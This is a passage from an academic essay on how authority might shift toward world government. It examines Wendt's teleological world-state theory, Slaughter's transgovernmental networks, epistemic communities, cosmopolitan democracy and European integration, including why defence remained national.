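The reasoning is sound for neighbours. If A and B were on different continents, A would have much less to lose from B's defeat, but collective security has to cover the whole world. If states that stand together survive, the result could also be two or three strong alliances facing one another. Wendt's examples of successful solidarity are the Concert of Europe after 1815, the coalition in the first Gulf War, the coalition against terrorism after 2001, and NATO's survival after the Cold War. None of them included every state, and several had an opponent.

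### From collective security to a world state

Under collective security, states promise to defend one another, and they may keep that promise for generations. Kant stopped at roughly this point. Wendt thinks this arrangement cannot last because every member is still sovereign. A member could leave and arm itself for an attack. Kant's remedy was disarmament, but nothing would stop a state from rearming. Wendt gives more weight to a sovereign state's right to decide that certain foreigners no longer count and may be killed, which leaves their safety dependent on the goodwill of others.

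Realist theorists, who expect states under anarchy to put their own security or power first, have the simpler objection that members of a collective security system will fail to help when an aggressor attacks. Wendt accepts that this objection has some force, though he expects solidarity to reduce the problem. But the objection suggests that collective security would collapse into an earlier stage, and Wendt has to show that its weaknesses would push states forward instead.

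Part of Wendt's answer is that the memory of war can lead states to integrate. The two world wars helped persuade Europeans to do so, and he suggests that a regional nuclear war might have a similar effect on the whole world. He also argues that states which already protect one another would find it hard to justify refusing to make that duty binding, since the only reason to refuse is to stay free to change their minds. His main reason, though, is that the struggle for recognition will continue as long as some depend on the goodwill of others, because they will see that protection as charity and keep demanding a right that someone can enforce.

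The argument about changing one's mind is incomplete, because a government may intend to keep its promise and still distrust the body that would interpret it. Britain and France, for example, could each intend to defend the other without wanting a global majority to decide when their soldiers must fight. A binding duty would protect everyone if solidarity faded, but weak states need that protection far more than strong ones do.

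Wendt calls the Great Powers "arguably the greatest hurdle" to a world state. They are less vulnerable than other states and can treat weaker ones more or less as they like. Their sovereignty also protects their wealth by allowing them to restrict immigration. In 2003 he saw the problem in the United States' reluctance to accept binding commitments.

Wendt expects two developments to change the Great Powers' calculation. As destructive weapons spread, small states and armed groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, will be able to threaten the Great Powers. Small and middle-sized states may also join together to form new Great Powers that balance the old ones. The existing powers will then have to choose between facing growing threats and accepting a legal order that satisfies those who threaten them. Wendt thinks a rational Great Power would choose the legal order, though the United States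 might take some time to recognise this.

This is the weakest part of the theory, because Great Powers have more than two options. They can deter a new challenger, disarm it, pay it off, or agree with a few other strong states to keep the most dangerous weapons from everyone else. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and the United States has since responded with deterrence, sanctions and talks, none of which required it to give up sovereignty. New Great Powers would have the same reasons as the old ones for refusing to join, and if they had nuclear weapons, they would recreate the stand-off that Kavka described.

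Hegel's master and slave are of little help here. The master is dissatisfied because he has no equal whose recognition would be worth having, but the Great Powers have one another. They can get respect from their peers without giving small countries the same standing.

### Could a world state last?

Even if the Great Powers agreed, Wendt would have to show that the new state would not collapse and restart the process. A world state could stop its members from seceding, which no form of anarchy can do. He admits that force alone would not hold it together for ever, and he considers three things that might destroy it from inside.

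The first is despotism, which was Kant's worry. In a world of many states, foreigners can help overthrow a tyrant, or the tyrant's subjects can at least flee. Under a world government they would have nowhere to go. Wendt replies that a despotic world state would be an empire, so the struggle for recognition would continue and the empire would not be the final stage. But Kant feared that such a government would be too secure to overthrow. If he was right, the system could also settle into a global tyranny, and calling that tyranny an empire does not rule it out.

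Wendt has a better answer to the milder worry that a world government would be too remote from its citizens. Large democracies already have this problem and survive, partly by leaving many decisions to local authorities. He also turns the charge of despotism against existing states, asking to whom the United States was accountable for the civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) argued that democracy is a reason to have a world state.

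*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports another reassurance from Deudney. Governments often use foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. But if its survival depended on preventing secession, it could use any independence movement to justify the same measures.

Such movements bring in the second danger, nationalism. If Wendt is right that independence prepares peoples to join a larger union by consent, the peoples that won independence long ago should be the most willing to accept a higher authority. The European Union partly supports this, since its members include many of the world's oldest states. But Britain, whose sovereignty nobody disputed, joined what became the Union in 1973 and left it in 2020. A people that consents to a union can later change its mind. If a world state had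 to keep that people in by force, it would no longer be giving them the free recognition that was supposed to make it stable.

The third problem comes from Wendt's own premise that every self needs recognition from another, because a state that includes everyone would have no outsider to recognise it. Wendt answers that the world state and its members would recognise each other, as governments and citizens already do. The world state could define itself against its own past instead of an outsider, just as present-day Germany defines itself partly by its difference from the Nazi state. This comparison helps only up to a point, because Germany also has neighbours that recognise it, so it cannot show that a memory would be enough. The memory of anarchy would also be weakest among people born centuries after it ended.

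In an endnote, Wendt adds a fourth danger, conflict over wealth. He thinks such conflict may delay a world state but is not a compelling reason for states to keep their sovereignty permanently. This fits badly with his remark that Great Powers owe much of their wealth to the right to restrict immigration. As long as large income differences remain, voters in rich countries have an obvious reason to keep that right.

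### Human choice

Wendt is one of the founders of constructivism, which holds that states and the structures around them shape each other. His best-known line is that anarchy is what states make of it. Against this background, Shannon complains that Wendt neglects human agency, although Wendt's argument also relies on it. Shannon argues that a constructivist should say that a world state is possible and that history can also move backward.

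Wendt had partly anticipated this. In the original article he holds that people decide which route the world takes and how fast, and that they remain responsible for how well life goes on the way. He advises governments that if a world state is coming, and is not too far off, they should accept international law now and get the best terms they can in the emerging global constitution. He also warns that belief in an inevitable future can be dangerous, since Nazis and Bolsheviks committed some of the worst crimes in history in the name of such a belief.

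In his 2005 reply to Shannon, Wendt argued that teleological thinking makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the eventual outcome. He said it also gives them hope of a world state and the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These may be good reasons to think about long-run outcomes, but they are not evidence that a world state is inevitable. If collectives can decide their own fate, they can presumably decide against a world state.

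Heikki Patomäki, a Finnish scholar of world politics, treats world history as open-ended. In his view, elements of a world state may develop, but they may not be completed or last. Much depends on whether people come to see the new authority as legitimate. His account keeps most of what is persuasive in Wendt's, including the pressure from weapons and the demand for recognition, but does not predict that a world state will result.

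An example with invented numbers shows how the two views differ. Suppose a world state has a 2 per cent chance of forming in each decade without one. The chance that one has formed is about 18 per cent after a century, 33 per cent after two centuries and 87 per cent after a thousand years. With unlimited time it approaches certainty, which is roughly what Wendt means by inevitable. But if a world state also has a 2 per cent chance of breaking up in each decade, then in the long run the world will have one only half the time. Wendt's prediction therefore depends as much on the world state being permanent as on its being likely to form.

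Wendt's argument also depends on the world surviving long enough. Suppose there is a further 1 per cent chance in each decade of a war that destroys civilisation. A world state would then come first in only two cases out of three. Wendt can set aside disasters from outside the system, but he can't set aside nuclear war, because in his own theory anarchy produces both the weapons and the occasions for using them. The mechanism that is supposed to drive states together could therefore destroy them before they unite. Deudney's conclusion, that a world republic is needed but not guaranteed, follows more naturally from the same premises.

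## Government networks: how officials build rules across borders

Wendt treats each state as a single actor that can fear, fight and recognise others, whereas Anne-Marie Slaughter focuses on the institutions within it. In *The Real New World Order*, Slaughter (1997) argued that the state was "disaggregating" into its courts, regulators, ministries and legislatures, rather than disappearing, and that these institutions increasingly deal directly with their counterparts abroad. A securities regulator who suspects a foreign broker of fraud, for example, can call the regulator in the broker's country without going through either foreign ministry.

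Slaughter disagreed with liberal internationalists, who wanted stronger global organisations, because she thought the major powers would never give up the sovereignty these would need. She also disagreed with those she called new medievalists, who expected power to pass from states to companies, campaign groups and other private bodies. She argued that private power is a poor substitute for law. A consumer boycott may do a little to protect a rain forest, for example, but most environmentalists would rather have a statute.

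Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, makes a broader case for networks of national officials. People need global rules, but they fear a distant central power and want rule-makers to answer to voters. A world government would be too distant and powerful, while loose partnerships of companies, experts and campaigners would leave it unclear who had decided what. Networks of national officials could in principle avoid both problems. Slaughter does not expect them to replace treaties or armies, and she accepts in the book's conclusion that some problems need powerful institutions above the state.

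The arguments so far concern what networks are good for. In a 2004 talk, also called *A New World Order*, Slaughter said she had "not tried to explain causally how these networks arose", so readers have to piece together an explanation from her examples.

### Kinds of network

Slaughter calls a network horizontal if it links national officials with their counterparts abroad, and vertical if it links them with a supranational body, to which states have delegated some of their authority. Vertical networks are rarer because states seldom delegate authority to such bodies.

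The European Union's court system is her main example of a vertical network. When a case in a national court raises a question of European law, the national judge can refer the question to the European Court of Justice and then apply the answer. The European Court has no police to enforce its rulings, but a government that wants to ignore the ruling has to defy its own judges.

Slaughter also sorts networks by purpose.

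| Purpose | What the officials do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Compare experience, collect good practice and train one another | US antitrust officials spent six months training their counterparts in New Zealand |
| Enforcement | Help one another apply national law | US and EU antitrust authorities alert each other to violations and expect the responsible authority to act |
| Harmonisation | Bring national rules into line with a common standard | Central bankers on the Basel Committee agreed on capital requirements for banks in 1988 |

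The categories overlap, since regulators can hardly help one another catch a fraudster without exchanging information. Judges also take part. When South Africa's highest judges found the death penalty unconstitutional in 1995, they referred to decisions from Hungary, India, Tanzania, Canada and Germany, none of which bound them. Legislators network less because they depend on voters at home, who may see foreign trips as a personal perk paid for with public money.

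### From contact to common rules

The process often starts when officials need help with a national task. As Slaughter recounts in *A New World Order*, Dutch environmental regulators asked their American counterparts for technical help in the mid-1980s. The two sides began working together and in the early 1990s organised conferences that scores of other regulators attended. In 1997 they founded the International Network for Environmental Compliance and Enforcement, which publishes enforcement principles, newsletters and training videos.

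Agencies that regularly exchange information often put the arrangement in writing. They prefer to use a memorandum of understanding, in which two or more agencies set out how they will work together. It is not a treaty, and neither the legislature nor the head of government has to negotiate or sign it.

Officials who expect to meet again also have a reason to keep their word, since a bad reputation will lose them help later. Slaughter makes this point informally, but it can be made precise using the earlier enforcement problem, in which each side gets 3 if both comply, 1 if both cheat and 5 if it alone cheats. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another round, and that once either side cheats, neither complies again. Complying is then worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth 5 once and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total.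 Complying is at least as good as cheating if *d* is one half or more.

No higher authority has to punish anyone in this example, provided each side can see what the other does. But if cheating once brought 25 instead of 5, *d* would have to be at least eleven twelfths. Reputation therefore works best among officials who expect many small dealings with one another, and much less well if a single betrayal could bring a large advantage.

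The next step is a common standard, such as a code of good practice or a model law. Slaughter takes an example from Andres Rigo, a former general counsel of the World Bank. The Bank wrote procurement guidelines for its own use and made them part of its loan agreements. Its officials then advised a UN commission on a model procurement law, which more than 20 countries have used to draft their own. An official who lacks expertise can adopt such a text with little effort and defend the choice to superiors. But the Bank had money to lend, so this example cannot show how far a standard would spread on its merits alone.

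Slaughter thinks networks have an advantage over treaties in getting rules adopted at home. Diplomats who negotiate a treaty must usually persuade their legislature to ratify it and pass laws to carry it out. A central banker who agrees to a capital requirement may already have the power to impose it on domestic banks. In Slaughter's terms, officials have "hard" power in their own countries but only "soft" power, meaning persuasion and example, over one another. Officials in networks sometimes need new laws too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally asks foreign regulators who lack the powers needed for close cooperation to obtain them from their legislatures.

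Some networks later acquire a charter or a secretariat. In October 1995, 25 supreme court justices or their representatives met in Washington and drafted a charter for an Organization of the Supreme Courts of the Americas. The charter provided for a meeting every three years and envisaged a permanent secretariat. It needed ratification by 15 supreme courts, not by governments, and had it by the following spring. Networks may also lead to treaties. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, on whose research Slaughter draws, argues that states can more easily conclude a formal agreement once their national rules have become similar.

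These examples show that each step is possible, but not how often one leads to the next. *The Power and Legitimacy of Government Networks* (Slaughter, 2004) described the effectiveness of networks as "more asserted than demonstrated". Slaughter also concedes that there was no good evidence of how far national rules had converged or how much networks had contributed. National rules might also converge because countries face similar problems or copy the largest market's rules.

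In her talk, Slaughter also said that a network can do more than hold discussions only if national leaders give it a task and promise to carry out the result, or if it is connected to a supranational institution that can implement its decisions. Both conditions depend on governments having already made a decision at a higher level. On this view, officials may supply the contacts, trust and draft rules, but not all of the authority.

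### Agencies and experts

Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, had already described direct dealings between units of different governments that cabinets and chief executives do not closely control. They observed that personal contacts among officials and conflicts between departments of the same government both make such dealings easier. An environment ministry that is losing an argument with its own finance ministry may find allies in environment ministries abroad. Slaughter notes that finance ministers can use agreement with their foreign counterparts to strengthen their position at home.

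Keohane and Nye also found that international organisations can help such coalitions form. Officials may meet through an existing organisation, so the organisation sometimes comes before the network. Slaughter distinguishes between regulatory networks that formed inside existing organisations, those created by executive agreements, and those that arose spontaneously from repeated contact. Only the spontaneous ones are clear cases of institutions growing from below.

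Peter Haas asked where officials get their ideas. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992), he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field. Its members, who need not be natural scientists, share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. In the politics of whaling, cetologists formed an epistemic community, while whaling managers were an economic interest group and environmentalists a lobbying coalition. Haas held that experts would withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

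Experts gain influence when politicians are unsure what their country's interests require, which can happen after a shock or when a problem is technically complex. Leaders then ask experts, who explain the likely consequences of each option and may change what leaders think they want. If the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their ideas become part of how these bodies routinely work. Haas argued that cooperation can then continue even after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

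This can happen in security too. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the international practice of nuclear arms control. Since there had been no nuclear war to learn from, leaders' expectations depended heavily on the experts' theories and models.

Haas did not claim that experts can overrule power. A study by G. John Ikenberry in the same collection examined the economists who helped plan the British and American economic settlement after the Second World War, and Haas concluded from it that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. It is also hard to say how typical the successes are. Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research had concentrated on scientists and on single cases, and single cases provide little evidence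 of how often experts fail.

### What networks need

Officials who meet across borders can produce common rules only if their agencies have real powers at home. If they cannot give orders to anybody, their standard remains advice until someone else adopts it, which is a difficulty for the national AI safety institutes. A network also achieves little if only one side has a capable agency. It can train officials in weaker agencies, but a legislature still has to give those agencies a budget and legal powers.

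The officials must also trust one another's professional standards. Slaughter describes a US judge in an insider-trading case who refused to defer to a Hong Kong court, saying that people there "practically give you a medal" for insider trading. The Hong Kong judge defended the local law and asked for comity, the respect that courts owe one another, instead of competition. Slaughter thinks differences in political ideology and corruption damage this trust more than differences in culture do.

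The last requirement is that the problem be closer to coordination than to enforcement. Slaughter calls regulatory agreements self-enforcing because each country can apply its own law better if the others keep the agreement too. That is true of securities fraud when both regulators want to catch the culprit, but much less true of an arms race. In 1997 she wrote that judicial and regulatory networks were "unlikely to be of much help" against a serious economic or military threat.

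### When interests diverge

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier argues that this limitation is more serious than Slaughter allows. National regulators answer to legislatures, courts and industries at home, so they cannot simply pursue the best policy for the world. They will disagree over any standard that burdens some countries more than others, and they have few ways to compensate the countries that lose out.

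Suppose adopting European antitrust standards would benefit Europe by 5 units and harm the United States by 2, while adopting American accounting standards would benefit the United States by 5 and harm Europe by 2. The losing side would reject either change on its own, but adopting both would leave each side 3 units better off. Heads of government could make that bargain, but antitrust officials have no authority over accounting. Verdier expects a network in this position to weaken its standards until nobody objects, or to adopt those of the most powerful states. Afterwards, regulators will come under pressure from their industries to relax the rules, and the network cannot stop them from doing so.

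Verdier tested this argument on networks in banking, securities and antitrust. The networks did fairly well where interests converged, for instance in reducing delays when several countries review the same merger. The Basel Committee's standards at first raised bank capital around the world, but banks gradually obtained looser treatment from their national regulators, and the Committee could do little to stop this. Securities regulators in the large markets cooperated against fraud but had more trouble with offshore financial centres, many of which attract business through lax regulation. Powerful countries resorted to coercing these centres through other bodies.

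*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) argues that Verdier asks too much of networks. States also break treaties, it notes, and large organisations such as the United Nations are often inactive because they have so many members. It considers networks useful for solving coordination problems, even if specialised regulators cannot trade concessions on antitrust standards for concessions on accounting standards.

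This is a good defence of networks as a way of governing, but failure rates are hard to compare because states may turn to treaties for the harder problems. The reply also barely explains how a body could acquire authority over states that want different things. Its author conceded that the main financial networks were almost silent in the crisis that began in 2008, when the G20 group of large economies coordinated what response there was.

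### Who sets the terms

Networks may also serve the interests of the strongest regulators. One securities regulator told Raustiala that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was spreading the "regulatory gospel" of American securities law. The commission trains hundreds of foreign regulators a year, and its memoranda deliberately promote features of the American system. *Regulatory Networks*, a literature review by Newman and Zaring (2013), found that political scientists have paid particular attention to how networks serve powerful regulators.

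Slaughter replies that foreign agencies flooded the Americans with requests for training, often because they were setting up a regulatory system from scratch and wanted a model that worked. Nor do countries always choose the American model, as Eastern European countries adopted the EU's approach to competition law. She adds that networks work by consensus, so if Egypt's justice minister says he cannot carry out a proposal, the US attorney general has to listen.

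Slaughter's examples of voluntary copying are persuasive, but consensus protects only the officials who take part in the decision, and even they may accept a bad rule if leaving the network would hurt them more. She acknowledges the danger that rich countries will dictate terms, and suggests rotating seats or regional networks that send representatives to larger ones. The objection concerns the content of the rules more than their origin, since a network can arise because officials need one another and still adopt the rules of its strongest member.

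Others object that networks amount to government by unelected officials. Regulators may agree on a standard in a meeting few voters have heard of, then present it at home as a technical matter. Slaughter proposes publishing who belongs to each network and when it meets, making officials answer at home for what they do abroad, and building networks of legislators to watch the regulators. She would also let companies and campaigners take part in discussions, as long as identifiable officials make the decisions.

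These measures would help voters see what their officials are doing. A legislature could still reject the resulting standard, but it might hesitate if dozens of countries had already adopted it. More oversight would also slow the networks, and Slaughter admits that her principles for making them fairer would probably make them slower and less flexible. Cosmopolitans take up the further question of whether citizens should have a direct say in global institutions.

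### Informal by choice

The antitrust case raises a more serious problem for the idea that networks grow into stronger institutions. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Verdier traces attempts to create a global competition regime back to the failed Havana Charter of 1947. When other countries again pressed for a treaty, American officials promoted a network instead. The resulting International Competition Network held its first conference in Naples in 2002. Slaughter explains that the United States preferred networks because it disagreed with many trading partners about antitrust policy and "had much to lose in multilateral negotiations".

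So the United States supported the network partly because the network could not bind anyone. Governments that choose a weak institution for that reason have no plan to strengthen it, and it may even make a treaty less likely by offering a substitute. Slaughter's defenders could reply that no treaty was within reach and that years of cooperation might make one acceptable later. Both are possible, but the case shows that an informal network is not necessarily the early stage of a stronger institution. If governments gave the network powers they had previously refused, that would be evidence of growth.

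### Slaughter's later assessment

Slaughter remained optimistic about networks. In *Opening Up the Order*, Slaughter and LaForge (2021) wrote that the networking of regulators, judges, mayors and governors had "only grown more pronounced" since 1997. They also noted that populist leaders had reasserted traditional ideas of sovereignty and that many voters approved.

In *Networked Planetary Governance*, an interview from August 2021, Slaughter said the Financial Stability Board, which grew out of networks of financial officials, was essential during the 2008 crisis. This is hard to reconcile with the silence that another defender of networks described in 2009. The dates explain part of the difference, since the G20's leaders established the Board only in April 2009, to replace a weaker forum whose response had disappointed that defender. The case fits the idea that networks acquire authority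 on their own less well than it fits Slaughter's earlier remark that networks need national leaders to give them tasks.

Slaughter said her book had neglected cities, and she now wanted networks to include more than national officials. She and LaForge propose "impact hubs", organisations that connect the most effective governments, companies, foundations and campaigners working on one problem. Their model is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which has a small secretariat and a board of public, private and civic representatives. On climate change, Slaughter suggested starting with mayors, businesses and smaller states, so that China and the United States would later feel pressure to join. This is a threshold process like the one in the ten-state example, and it works only if the great powers' thresholds are low enough for that pressure to move them.

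Slaughter said that networks outside government cannot match what governments can do, and that "if a government really wants to shut you down, they will." Her interviewers then asked whether climate policy might need a central institution that could impose decisions by force. She answered that the hierarchical thinking behind the question was outdated, but she did not say how a network would make an unwilling great power comply.

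## Cosmopolitan accounts of the gradual transfer of authority

Officials in a government network answer at most to voters at home. Cosmopolitans object that these officials do not answer to the foreigners their decisions affect. Archibugi (2004), in *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics*, gives the example of France's nuclear tests on the Pacific atoll of Mururoa, which ended in 1996. An elected government ordered the tests and the French public gained whatever security they brought, but the environmental risk fell on people around the South Pacific, most of whom had no vote in France.

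Cosmopolitans hold that legitimate authority comes from individuals, so an institution should answer to the people it affects, wherever they live. Networks of officials cannot fully meet this standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Slaughter rejected a global parliament as infeasible and unwieldy.

### Cosmopolitan democracy

In the early 1990s, Archibugi and the British political theorist David Held put forward the best-known cosmopolitan programme. *Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011) defines it as an attempt to create democratic governance at several levels, including the global one, and to let citizens take part in world politics independently of their governments. No level would command the others, and courts would settle disputes over overlapping responsibilities under a global constitution. The International Court of Justice, which can now hear a dispute between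 states only if both accept its jurisdiction, would no longer need their consent. A world parliament would sit beside the UN General Assembly, at first probably as a forum without real powers.

The case for a parliament rests partly on the difficulty of counting votes by state. Archibugi calculated that countries with only 5 per cent of the world's people could form a majority in the General Assembly. Weighting votes by population would have given six countries a permanent majority. Elected representatives could divide along lines other than nationality, as the party groups in the European Parliament do.

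Deciding who counts as affected is harder. Archibugi and Held point out that the oil industry affects its shareholders, workers and customers as well as the citizens of oil-producing countries, and that nobody has settled how much weight each should have. They would let the world parliament help decide. In his 2015 talk, Wendt went further, arguing that everyone on the planet must have a say in how the world is divided, because any smaller group that drew its own boundary would already have excluded outsiders from the decision.

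Archibugi and Held mainly offer a proposal, but they also ask who might bring it about. Their candidates include migrants, trade unions, campaigners and even multinational companies, which want reliable courts for their contracts. Each group would press for the reforms that suited it, and successful reforms would encourage imitation elsewhere. This causal account is loose, and they acknowledge that efforts to democratise world politics had achieved "very modest results so far".

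Their most important example is the International Criminal Court, which campaigners helped to create and which opened in 2002. It tries individuals, including political leaders, but in its early years it dealt mostly with African suspects, many of them rebels whom their own governments had denounced. The United States, China and Russia have never joined. Similarly, sixty-six states had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice by 2011, but Britain is now the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts it. Pressure from civil society can help to create a court, but it has not brought most of the great powers under its jurisdiction.

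### Recommendation and explanation

Luis Cabrera's 2004 book *Political Theory of Global Justice* illustrates the gap between showing that an institution is needed and explaining who would create it. Cabrera argues that sovereign states are biased toward their own citizens and will go on neglecting people born in poor countries, so justice requires states to integrate and eventually form a world state. But the bias he describes also makes his recommendation harder to carry out, because the more strongly rich states favour their own citizens, the less likely they are to follow it.

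Other cosmopolitans argue mainly about what is possible. Cabrera (2010) called a later book by Archibugi the most detailed statement yet of how some form of cosmopolitan democracy "could be realized". Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, argues that a world government may be more plausible and desirable than people assume. Neither claim implies that a world government will come about.

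Archibugi offers one historical mechanism. He argues that welfare states arose because workers won political rights and used them to bargain for social ones, not because the upper classes were compassionate. Votes in global institutions might help the world's poor in the same way. But workers could also strike, and their employers depended on them. The poorest people in the world have much less leverage over foreign governments. The mechanism also begins only after someone has given them the vote.

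In *World Government is Here!*, Robert Goodin argues that a world government is already forming, in much the way national governments once did. This is a useful corrective, since people tend to compare the United Nations with a mature state instead of a young one. Under the first American constitution, in force from 1781, Congress could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money, much as the UN relies on contributions from its members.

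The American union needed more than gradual growth to overcome this weakness. Delegates wrote a new constitution in 1787 that let Congress tax, and a civil war later settled whether a state could leave. Other leagues never became states. The German Confederation, founded in 1815, broke up in 1866 when its two largest members went to war. Anyone who studies only the governments that survived will overestimate how often weak institutions grow strong.

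Goodin and Wendt disagree partly over what counts as a state. Wendt accepted that if the definition did not require a monopoly of force, a world state might already exist in the UN, but he thought using that definition would make his argument "easier but less interesting". So Goodin can be right that something like a government is forming while Wendt is right that it is not yet a state.

### Spillover in Europe

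According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Mitrany thought "a spreading web of international activities and agencies" could bring integration and peace. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas developed a theory of how such a web might spread, through a process called spillover. Governments integrate one sector, and this creates problems that they can solve only by integrating another. Companies, unions and officials who benefit then shift their lobbying, and eventually some of their loyalty, to the new centre.

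Haas was studying the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, so that war between them would become materially impossible. Six states signed the treaty creating the Community in 1951. Its High Authority could give binding orders to companies and fine them. National railways could undermine the common market in steel by charging more to carry foreign steel, so the High Authority's officials also had reason to take up freight rates. In 1957 the six states agreed to extend the common market to most of their economies.

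Courts supplied a second mechanism. After Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, challenged an import duty, the European Court of Justice ruled in 1963 that private parties could rely on the treaty in national courts. A year later the Court held that European law prevails over conflicting national law. An importer could then enforce the treaty even if no government wanted to. Individuals gained the kind of standing cosmopolitans want, though they gained it through a treaty between states.

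The euro later produced a textbook example of spillover. Member countries shared a currency but each supervised its own banks, so bank failures in one country could endanger the currency they all used. After the debt crisis that began around 2010, governments gave the European Central Bank the job of supervising the largest banks.

Governments could also resist. In 1965 Charles de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from Community meetings over farm finance and the move to majority voting. They returned the next year under an understanding that in practice let a government hold up decisions it considered vital. Haas had not expected nationalism to be so strong, and by 1975 he was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent. Integration sped up again in the 1980s, when governments accepted majority voting on much of the law for the single market. French and Dutch voters rejected a European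 constitution in 2005, but most of its content returned in a treaty that took effect in 2009. Britain's departure in 2020 was a more lasting reversal.

Spillover helps explain why governments kept facing demands for more integration, but it does not explain why they gave in to some and refused others.

Europe is also a test of the cosmopolitan idea that common institutions can create a common people. Archibugi argues that shared institutions turned diverse colonists in the United States into one nation. In Europe, a common people appears to be forming slowly, if at all. The European Parliament gained powers after its first direct elections in 1979, yet turnout fell from about 62 per cent that year to 43 per cent in 2014, before recovering to about 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024.

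### Why defence stayed national

The six tried to integrate defence almost at once. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Western Europe. France, wary of a new German army, proposed a European one, and the six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in 1952. By the time the French National Assembly considered it in August 1954, Stalin was dead and the fighting in Korea had stopped. The Assembly rejected the treaty by 319 to 264, and West Germany rearmed within NATO instead.

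A foreign threat prompted the boldest plan for European integration, which failed partly because the threat seemed to recede. This complicates Archibugi's remark that Europe has integrated without a foreign threat.

Later treaties gave the European Union a foreign and security policy, but major decisions still need unanimity, and each member remains responsible for its own national security. In response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Union helped pay for weapons sent to Kyiv. In 2025 governments agreed on up to €150 billion in EU loans for arms purchases. Member governments have pooled money and some procurement, but no EU body can order a member's soldiers to fight.

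The mechanisms that worked in the market are much weaker here.

| Mechanism | In the European market | In defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | A shared market or currency creates problems that call for more shared rules | States can buy weapons together and still decide separately whether to use them |
| Pressure from groups across borders | Exporters gain from common rules and lobby for them | Few organised groups gain when a state gives up command of its troops |
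| Courts and individual rights | Companies and citizens can enforce EU law in national courts | The treaties keep most foreign and security policy outside the European Court's jurisdiction |

Spillover can also stop even though it grows stronger at every step. Suppose that governments lose 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of control in four successive economic transfers of authority, and would lose 10 by transferring authority over defence. The first transfer brings a gain of 2, and each completed transfer adds 1 to the gain from the next. The economic transfers therefore bring gains of 2, 3, 4 and 5, each larger than the loss, so governments make all four. Transferring defence would bring a gain of 6, which is 4 less than the loss, so they stop there.

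A serious threat could raise the gain from a common defence, while an outside protector could lower it, as the United States did by defending Western Europe through NATO. In this example, spillover can succeed in other areas without extending to defence. Predicting that it will eventually extend to defence requires a further argument about threats, protectors or what people are willing to share.

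Wendt acknowledged in 2015 that European states had delegated least in defence, though he expected further consolidation there in the near future. Spending and procurement have since moved towards consolidation, but command has not.

### The rogue Great Power

Wendt's main objection to governance without a state is that a "rogue" Great Power could still use force as it liked. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* argues that, as a result, a sovereign state would sooner or later start a war, the institutions that failed to stop it would lose their authority, and the old system of states would return.

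The first half of this claim is hard to dispute, but the second does not follow, because an institution can fail to prevent war and still keep its authority in other areas, such as civil aviation. The UN did not stop the invasions of Iraq in 2003 or Ukraine in 2022, and its members still use it for a great deal of other business.

Archibugi argues that states often respect norms even when nobody can force them to. He thinks breaking international rules would become harder if the world's citizens had ratified them. In his account, governments and international institutions would still share the use of force, under the control of courts, in "voluntary and revocable alliances".

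The European Union shows how far an institution can enforce its rulings without police. In 2021 the European Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over judicial independence. When Poland refused, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. This leverage depended on Poland receiving more from the EU budget than it paid in. An institution has no such leverage over a Great Power that wants little from it. Archibugi concedes that the lack of international approval did not stop the United States and Britain from invading Iraq.

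Held had gone further than voluntary alliances. *Democracy In A Globalized World* quotes his 1995 call for a "permanent shift" of a growing share of states' coercive capability to regional and global institutions. Such a shift would answer Wendt's objection better than an alliance that its members can leave. It would also bring cosmopolitan democracy closer to the decentralised world state that Wendt describes, although Archibugi insists that Held never argued for a global government.

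Kant also wavered over how much power a federation of states should have. In his 1784 essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states would draw their security from a federation with "a united power". By 1795 he preferred a federation that would not acquire the powers of a state, though he still thought reason pointed toward a world republic. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas reads Kant's federation as "a transitional stage en route to a world republic".

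### Transitional forms

Wendt uses almost the same expression, calling federations and other arrangements without a monopoly of force "only transitional structures". Slaughter's networks would belong in this group. Because his theory leaves open the route to a world state, he can accept most of what Slaughter, Haas and Archibugi observe about the growth of authority. In 2015 Wendt said a world state would probably evolve "very gradually and voluntarily", much like the European Union. He also saw an early form of collective authority in the Great Powers' growing use of UN approval for military action, though he noted that they had acted without it in Kosovo and Iraq.

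Archibugi and Held also describe their reforms as transitional steps, but say they cannot deduce a final goal. The two accounts are largely compatible on the steps, but differ on whether the process has a single final goal and whether it must include a monopoly of force.

In the same talk, Wendt offered a new reason for taking the last step. Liberal democrats believe that everyone has the same basic rights and that those who hold power should answer to the people it affects. Yet their governments claim the right to kill foreigners without answering to them. He thinks Americans will eventually find this contradiction intolerable and choose to join a world state. In this argument, a cosmopolitan principle causes political change because people act on what they believe is right.

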